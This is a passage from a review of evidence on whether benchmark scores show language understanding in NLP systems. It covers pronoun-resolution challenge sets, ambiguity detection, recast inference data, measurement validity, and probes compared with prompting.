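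The drop may be partly due to a change in scoring. For the original sentences, Gevers and colleagues added up the probabilities of the words after the blank, and those words are the same for both candidates. When the blank is at the end, no words follow it, so they scored the candidates themselves, which gives a common or short name an advantage whatever the sentence means. They see the new score as a more direct measure of the model's choice, but the experiment changes the wording and the scoring together, so it can't show how much each contributes to the drop. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters also had an oddly low baseline of 66% on the original sentences, below the 9-billion version and far below the 83.7% that its developers report.

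### From schemas to ordinary pronouns

If schemas are the hardest pronoun problems, a system that solves them should find the pronouns in ordinary text easy. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, put this assumption into a form they could test. Let U(θ, C) be the accuracy of system θ on the challenge set C, and let D be another dataset for the same task. The assumption is that, for any two systems θ and φ,

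U(θ, C) > U(φ, C) ⟹ U(θ, D) > U(φ, D)

If one system beats another on schemas but loses to it on ordinary text, then doing better on schemas doesn't guarantee doing better on ordinary text. Porada and Cheung looked for such reversals using 11 datasets. Five contained schemas or similar problems, and six contained ordinary text in which annotators had marked what the pronouns refer to. To make the two types comparable, they turned each pronoun in the ordinary text into a choice between its real referent and one other candidate from the same passage.

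Their rule-based system, dcoref, applies ten sets of hand-written rules in turn, such as that a pronoun and its referent must agree in gender and number. The assumption held in the comparison with dcoref. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and no examples in its prompt, generally did better than dcoref on both the schemas and ordinary text, though its scores depended on the prompt.

The results were different with Maverick, a supervised system trained on OntoNotes, a collection of news, conversations and web text. Porada and Cheung compared it with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they gave 32 solved examples in its prompt. The last column gives results for a combination of the two.

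| Dataset | Type of text | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OntoNotes | news, conversations, web | 96 | 87 | 93 |
| OntoGUM | many genres | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| PreCo | English exams | 94 | 88 | 95 |
| ARRAU | news and conversations | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 88 | 77 | 91 |
| KnowRef | altered forum posts | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| DPR | twin sentences | 78 | 82 | 85 |
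| SuperGLUE's schemas | schemas | 73 | 77 | 79 |
| WSC273 | schemas | 71 | 82 | 84 |
| WinoGrande, with pronouns | schema-like | 60 | 80 | 81 |

Llama led by 4 to 20 points on the four sets of constructed problems, and Maverick led by 3 to 11 points on the five sets of ordinary text in the table. The table omits a sixth set of ordinary text because it has only 80 problems. KnowRef is an exception among the schema-like sets, perhaps because it is based on real forum posts. These results show that a system can solve schemas better than another without resolving ordinary pronouns better.

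Maverick's lead on OntoNotes is the least convincing because Maverick was trained on that collection, and the test set shares much of its vocabulary with the training set. A version trained on PreCo instead scored only 71% on OntoNotes, well below Llama's 87%. Maverick's leads on OntoGUM, PreCo, ARRAU and GAP are better evidence because it was not trained on any of them. Llama might do better with other prompts, as Porada and Cheung acknowledge, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. A current model could well beat Maverick on every collection, but that would not make the assumption true in general.

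Porada and Cheung first suspected that Llama found schemas easier because it neglected gender and number, which never help with schemas but often help in ordinary text. They added facts about such features to the prompt, for example "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male." This hardly changed accuracy on ARRAU's development data, which went from 86% to 87% with gender and stayed between 84% and 86% with other features. Accuracy rose to 99% when they put the correct answer in the prompt, so Llama could use facts given in this way.

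A better explanation, given the combined system's results, is that Maverick seems to be better at following the people and things a text keeps mentioning, and Llama at resolving pronouns for those it mentions rarely. The combined system uses Maverick's answer if Maverick finds more than two mentions of the pronoun's referent in the text, and Llama's answer otherwise. This rule matched or beat both Maverick and Llama on every set in the table except OntoNotes and KnowRef. A schema is one or two sentences long, so it has few repeated mentions for Maverick to follow.

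Porada and Cheung also suggest that schemas suit language models because the right referent is always the noun that fits best in the pronoun's place. This is not always true in ordinary text. "A man came in. He sat down" is about one man, but "A man came in. A man sat down" sounds as if it is about two. Substitution can also remove the clue given by a pronoun's gender. In "Anna called Tom because he was late", "he" can only be Tom, yet "Anna called Tom because Anna was late" also makes sense. Recast DPR makes the same substitution, so it too favours models that assess plausibility over models that track what each pronoun refers to. Porada and Cheung did not test their explanation directly.

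In his thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) also examined plausibility judgements on their own. He used models built on RoBERTa to judge how plausible simple events were, such as a kid liking marmalade, and then replaced the nouns with more general or more specific ones. The judgements were inconsistent across these levels. Even the ability that helps models do well on schemas was therefore less stable in such models than their scores suggest.

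### Pronouns with no clear referent

Every item in a schema test has one right answer, so these tests don't measure whether a model can detect an ambiguous pronoun. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested both pronoun resolution and ambiguity detection with 1,930 sentences from AmbiCoref, a 2023 dataset. About half the sentences favour one referent, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question". The others leave the referent open, as in "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon".

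The researchers asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B who the pronoun referred to, first with just the question and then with prompts that allowed the answer "ambiguous". They also tried two of these prompts on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Who answered | Prompt | Right referent in clear sentences | Ambiguity noticed in open ones |
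| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | only the question | 90.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | may answer "ambiguous" | 86.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | think step by step | 42.9 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | only the question | 87.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | may answer "ambiguous" | 41.9 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | stop and consider the context | 37.3 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o | "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved" | 5.2 | 99.6 |
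| o3 | may answer "ambiguous" | 41.6 | 73.2 |
| o3 | stop and consider the context | 36.0 | 84.5 |
| People | five levels of certainty | 76.8 | 78.5 |

No prompt got a model to do well at both resolving clear sentences and identifying ambiguous ones. When the models identified more of the ambiguous sentences, they also labeled more of the clear ones ambiguous. Still, their answers weren't just random. If a model could resolve 90% of clear sentences but answered "ambiguous" at random, its two scores would always add up to between 90 and 100. Llama's first two rows add up to little more than that, but GPT-4o's best row adds up to 127.

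People's scores add up to 155, but the scoring favored them. They could answer "definitely", "probably" or "mostly ambiguous", and the researchers counted "probably Matthew" as correct in a clear sentence but as noticing the ambiguity in an open one. If only "definitely" counts as a choice, people were right in 50.9% of the clear sentences, and their sum falls to 129, hardly more than GPT-4o's. The clear sentences are also not entirely clear, since Joshua might have been the one with a question. The study shows a trade-off in the models but doesn't establish that people avoid it.

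The models also did worse on sentences about women than on sentences about men. All the people in each sentence have the same gender, so gender can't help identify the referent. With the five levels of certainty, GPT-4o chose correctly in 52.3% of the clear sentences about men and 34.9% of those about women. The figures were 47.9% and 29.3% for Llama, and 52.9% and 49.1% for humans.

Shore and colleagues then tested both models on ambiguous inference pairs, some with unclear pronouns. The models usually gave an ordinary inference label. Depending on the prompt, they identified the ambiguity in 0% to 21% of the 62 ambiguous items. Recast datasets such as DPR cannot test this because they accept only "entailed" or "not entailed".

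### Harder references

The problems from the 2016 competition come from books, newspapers and magazines, and some require more insight into people than the schemas do. In one, Mama sits down beside Sarah, and then "Gently she stroked her hair and let the child weep." A reader has to understand comforting to see that "she" is Mama. These problems have no twins, so a system may be able to solve some of them from word order. The best score rose from 58% in 2016 to 90% in 2019, when researchers trained BERT further on DPR. That is close to the 90.1% people scored on a similar set, but the test has only about 60 problems, so a few lucky answers can change a score by several points.

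Other references are harder because no noun in the text names the referent. Kocijan and colleagues give two examples that schema tests leave out. In "I hiked for an hour and it tired me out", "it" is the hiking, an event that only a verb has mentioned. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", "they" are the staff, whom a reader has to infer from "hospital", a link linguists call bridging. Negation causes the opposite problem, a noun without a referent. After "Anna has a dog", "it" can refer to the dog, but after "Anna doesn't have a dog", there is usually no dog to refer to.

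The recasting method behind DPR can't handle these cases as it stands. It replaces the pronoun with a noun from the sentence, and neither "an hour tired me out" nor "the hospital sent me home" quite expresses what the pronoun means. Someone would have to write "the hiking" and "the staff" by hand. Ordinary text contains many such references, and OntoNotes marks some verbs as referents. But Porada and Cheung kept only pronouns that refer back to a noun phrase, so Maverick's 96% and Llama's 87% don't cover such references.

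## What a test score shows about language understanding

Translation encoders scored 50% on DPR, the recast pronoun set. Concluding from this score that they don't understand language requires two inferences. The first is that the encoders do not capture complex anaphora, and the second is that a system must capture complex anaphora to understand language. Poliak and colleagues defended the second when they tested the encoders. They argued that capturing proto-roles, paraphrase and anaphora is necessary for understanding language, though perhaps not sufficient, because people can label the test pairs consistently and a finished system should be able to do the same.

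This reason applies better to DPR than to the other two sets. One annotator provided the ratings for SPR, the proto-role set, and the raters for FN+, the paraphrase set, often disagreed with each other. A system's answers could differ from many of those labels even if it understood the sentences as well as a person does.

The test format also requires explicit judgements about meaning, which ordinary language use does not. The test-taker has to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a text. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements of another kind, about grammar. Competent speakers have to work out what "it" refers to, but they don't have to be able to label sentence pairs.

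### Failure, success and training on the format

Let U stand for "the system understands language", C for "it captures the phenomenon" and H for "it scores high on the test". Poliak and colleagues' claim is that U implies C. To argue from a low score to a lack of understanding, one also needs C to imply H:

not H ⟹ not C ⟹ not U

In their paper on the larger recast collection, the DNC, Poliak and colleagues wrote that a high score might not be conclusive proof of human-level reasoning, but that nobody should attribute human-level understanding to a system that does poorly. The second claim holds only if a system that captures the phenomenon would have scored well. As discussed earlier, such a system could score poorly if a linear readout cannot compare two vectors, if the task needs world knowledge but has only some 2,000 training pairs, or if the labels are wrong. It also matters that the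 low scores are for a vector that the translation systems never relied on by itself.

A high score does not show that an encoder captures a phenomenon if a model can score high in some other way. When a classifier that was given only the hypotheses beat the translation encoders on SPR and FN+, Poliak and colleagues conceded that they had to reconsider comparison with the majority baseline as a sign of what encoders learn, but not the use of recast data.

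Both weaknesses are matters of degree, which Bayes' rule makes precise:

P(C | pass) / P(not C | pass) = [P(pass | C) / P(pass | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

A pass multiplies the odds that the encoder captures the phenomenon by the first factor on the right. A fail multiplies them by the corresponding ratio for failing. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Test | Passes if it captures the phenomenon | Passes if it does not | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a fail on the odds |
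| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has shortcuts | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Has a weak readout | 50% | 10% | × 5 | × 0.56 |
| Has neither problem | 90% | 10% | × 9 | × 0.11 |

A high score is weak evidence of language understanding when a model can pass the test using shortcuts, so a hypothesis-only baseline is mainly useful for interpreting high scores. When scores are low, a better readout helps researchers tell whether the encoder lacks the information or the original readout failed to extract it.

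Even a test with neither problem would not justify the inference from C to U. Poliak and colleagues acknowledged that understanding involves more phenomena than the DNC covers.

When a network is trained on the test's own format, success shows that it can learn some rule that fits such items, but the rule may be narrow. After retraining on comparisons, InferSent's network scored almost 100%, but its answers still depended on which noun phrases it had seen in which type of sentence. Without such training, failure is harder to interpret. For example, the network trained on Multi-NLI did badly on the DNC, perhaps because the hypotheses looked unfamiliar. The best compromise is to train on the format and test on content that the training could not have covered, as Goodwin and colleagues did with new nouns and verbs.

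### Whether two tests measure the same thing

The argument so far rests on the assumption that everyone means the same thing by "the phenomenon". Porada examines this assumption for coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, using the social science concept of measurement validity. A measurement is valid to the extent that it reflects what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can't directly observe the ability to resolve references, so they infer it from observable evidence, such as agreement with human annotators.

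Porada illustrates the idea with two thermometers. If τ is the temperature, a simple model of their readings is

x₁ = w₁τ + ε₁
x₂ = w₂τ + ε₂

where each w is a thermometer's scale and each ε its error. If both work, their readings rise and fall together. If they disagree about which of two rooms is warmer by more than their errors can explain, at least one of them is responding to something other than temperature.

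Coreference has no agreed definition. PreCo, a collection of texts from English exams, contains the sentences "Melting permafrost can also destroy trees and forests" and "When holes in the ground form, trees fall into them and die." Its annotators linked the two mentions of "trees". Under the guidelines of OntoNotes, the usual training set, annotators would normally leave them unlinked, because both mentions are generic, meaning trees in general. Porada trained the same system, LingMess, once on each collection and measured the F1 scores of both versions on PreCo.

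| Mentions in PreCo | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| Generic nouns | 12.0 | 70.5 |

The overall score alone doesn't show whether a model fails to resolve references or follows another definition. Different definitions may explain part of the overall gap of 12 points, which looks like a failure to generalise. On generic nouns the gap is 58 points, and much of it must come from links that the model trained on OntoNotes had learned not to make. Generic nouns and three other types that the two collections treat differently make up about a third of PreCo's mentions. Porada doesn't claim to have proved that the definitions cause the drop, and the two collections also contain different kinds of text.

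Tests of the same ability should also rank models in the same order, which social scientists call convergent validity. Porada compared LingMess with a larger system, LinkAppend, both trained on OntoNotes. LinkAppend did better on four of five other collections, but on LitBank, a set of literary texts, it scored 64.3 and LingMess scored 65.5. Porada suggests that LingMess links fewer expressions, which lowers its scores elsewhere but helps on LitBank, where annotators marked only certain kinds of mention. LitBank's test set has only ten documents, so chance could also explain the 1.2-point difference. His pronoun experiments, in which a language model did better on schemas and a specialised system did better on ordinary text, are better evidence that such tests can rank models differently.

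A score may also reflect something the test was not meant to measure. Porada rebuilt five coreference systems from different years and gave them the same underlying language model. Most of the improvement reported over five years disappeared, and the oldest design performed best on new kinds of text. Researchers had apparently credited the designs with gains that came from better language models.

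Researchers who test sentence encoders use "compositionality" to describe both vectors that can be predicted from their parts and vectors that encode who did what. In the comparison by Mahajan and colleagues, the encoder with the best benchmark average barely separated paraphrases from scrambled sentences.

### Why a vector and its model can disagree

Even with an agreed definition, a probe on a model's internal vector and the model's own answer can lead to opposite conclusions. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traces one such case in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The model received a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy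 was exactly 50%.

A linear probe on the model's internal vectors separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers trained it on 29 of 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so it could not have relied on memorising the structures.

When a model must choose between two words, its answer depends on a single number, the margin m, which it computes from its final vector h:

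m = u · h

Here u is the difference between the output weights for YES and NO, and the model outputs YES when the margin m is positive. Suppose that valid conclusions have margins near 9 and invalid ones near 7. The model then outputs YES for all of them, although a threshold of 8 would separate them perfectly. Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern. Its margin reached an AUROC of 0.89, but it was positive for every item and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When the researchers moved the threshold to a value they had chosen using other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt gave almost the same accuracy, mainly because it shifted the margins towards zero.

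Most of this "hidden" knowledge was therefore already in the model's output probabilities, one step before the answer. If the probe did well but the margin ranked the items no better than chance, the vector would contain information that the output weights don't use. If both did badly, there would be no sign of the information. Villuri and colleagues found a case close to this when the model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, where the probe reached only 0.58 and the margin 0.54.

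To check the 0.96, a probe was run on vectors computed from the conclusion alone, a control familiar to NLI researchers. It still reached 0.82, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. The exception was a small group of invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones but swapped the roles. On these, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. This is surprisingly good evidence of composition for a model that answers YES to everything, though the items are artificial and the largest model in the study has 8 billion parameters.

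That larger model failed in another way, writing neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.98, but it answered only 84.8% of the questions correctly, while a model half its size answered 93.2% correctly.

A model can also give answers that a probe can't find. A probe usually reads one vector, taken from one position or averaged over several, while the model can use its vectors for every token and write out intermediate steps. When Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy rose to 90%. A sentence encoder adapted from a language model lacks both advantages because it outputs a single vector, trained for matching texts.

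### Probing and prompting on analogies

In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probing with prompting on two kinds of analogy. In the rhetorical task, a model had to find passages in Augustine's Latin sermons that matched a given passage in form, as "health might be wounded" matches "life might die". In the narrative task, it had to find stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story, even when the characters and setting differ.

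The measure is mean average precision. For each correct candidate, one calculates the share of candidates up to that rank that are correct, and then averages these shares. If the correct candidates are in first and fourth place, the result is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Task | Llama 1B, probed | Llama 1B, prompted | Llama 8B, prompted | GPT-5.2, prompted | Claude Opus 4.5, prompted |
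| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhetorical | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Narrative | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

On the rhetorical task, the small Llama model scored five times as high when probed as when prompted. On stories, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when prompted than Llama did when probed. But that comparison involves different models, and outsiders can't probe the internal vectors of the two commercial ones, so it shows only that the narrative task is solvable. The recipe study described earlier is better evidence that prompting can reveal more than probing in the same model, because its models answered direct questions more accurately than any probe predicted.

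The rhetorical gap may have little to do with rhetoric. Matching passages tend to be close together in a sermon, and a baseline that used only their distance scored 0.98, higher than any probe on the vectors alone. A token's vector can reflect its position, so the probes may have detected how close the passages were. The researchers shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove this cue, so the probes and the prompted models were not tested on quite the same task.

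The agreement on stories may also reflect chance performance by both methods. When prompted, the two Llama models ranked a correct story above an incorrect one 49% and 45% of the time, so their score of 0.35 is about what random ordering would give. If the probes ranked a similar mix of candidates, their score of 0.35 is also close to chance. McGovern and colleagues conclude that researchers should use prompting and probing together. This is sensible only if both methods get the same cues and each has a baseline.

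### Reading internal states or judging behaviour

The main reason to look inside a model is that its answers may not show what it has computed, as was the case with Qwen3-0.6B. Internal evidence can also help explain a correct answer, since a model may reach it through a shortcut.

One reason to judge models by their behaviour is that information in a vector may play no part in what the model does. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared syntax probes with performance on BLiMP, a large set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and concluded that across 32 models the probes fail to explain that performance. Probe results can also have simpler explanations. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as the internal vectors did, or better. Behaviour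 also matters because people who use a language model get its answers, whatever its vectors contain. Porada notes that the field has mostly judged systems by whether they can do tasks that seem to require understanding.

A model's behaviour can also be measured in more than one way. One can ask the model which of two sentences is better, or compare the probabilities it gives them. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), Gemma 3 models without chat training scored higher on grammar when their probabilities were compared than when they were asked questions. For the languages with the most training text, the difference in accuracy was 47 percentage points in the model with 1 billion parameters and 7 points in the one with 27 billion.

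Newer models sometimes do better when asked to choose between sentences than when scored by the probabilities they assign. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. If a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, then it "only serves drinks at the BAR", but it doesn't follow that it "only serves DRINKS at the bar". Every model assigned the right sentence a higher probability more often than chance. The small models did worse when asked to choose, but Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached 95.3%, well above its score by probability. Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasize words in their own text unprompted, which distorts the probabilities, but can still judge emphasis in text they are given. Consistent with this, the probability scores fell further than the scores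 for choosing when he replaced capitals and bold type with random symbols.

His scoring removes the problem that Villuri and colleagues found. He presented each pair in both orders and added up the log-probabilities of the right and the wrong answers, so a constant preference for answering "A" cancels out. The 95.3% therefore measures how well the model tells the sentences apart. Accuracy might be lower for a user who asked about each pair only once and read the reply.

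### What counts as understanding

Some critics take failures on language tests as evidence that language models lack understanding. Porada holds a moderate version of this view, that the models beat earlier systems but fail to generalise in ways one would expect of a person. His most striking example is a model that can rate a person breathing as plausible and a dentist breathing as implausible. That result dates from 2021 and came from models built on RoBERTa. An argument from failures needs evidence from current models, and many of the failures in this field come from 2018 encoders. Millière (2024) already wrote in *Language Models as Models of Language* that language models match or exceed people on many language tasks once thought intractable for machines. Gemma 4's result on stress and the results of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on analogies are more recent evidence of the same kind.

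Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, quoted in *Large language models have learned to use language*, argue that the models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". If understanding requires intentions, or a connection between words and the world, then no score on SPR or DPR could establish it, and the old failures don't strengthen the argument. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects such requirements. It follows the linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that a language is the totality of its texts, and argues that the models are imperfect tools because they model only language. The two sides disagree about what language and understanding are, so better test items would not settle the dispute.

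On a narrower reading, many of the failures show only what information a single vector keeps. This fits the results on scrambled sentences, where BERT did well once it could read both sentences together. But InferSent failed on comparisons even when used with the classifier it had been trained with, so the whole system failed there. And a search engine that stores one vector per document can use only the information in that vector, so these failures still matter for it.

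*What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) proposes treating understanding as more than one ability. It distinguishes formal competence, the mastery of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, the use of language to do things in the world. Its example of a system with only shallow understanding is GPT-2, which had remarkable formal competence but struggled with functional competence. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, but lack the body, continual learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. It recommends asking which tasks a model can perform reliably instead of whether it has a mind.

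Knowing facts about a language may also be a separate ability from using it. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which tests models on problems from the linguistics olympiad, also gave nine large models multiple-choice questions about the languages involved. The models correctly answered 72% to 94% of the questions about facts concerning a language, but only 37% to 75% of the questions asking which language a word came from. Guessing would give 25%. Children, by contrast, speak a language long before they can state facts about it.

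Separating linguistic ability from knowledge of the world also changes what the recast tests can show. Working out who chased whom in an unfamiliar sentence depends mostly on grammar, so a failure there is evidence against a system's linguistic ability. A failure on DPR may not be, since the system may only lack knowledge of the world, such as facts about bees.
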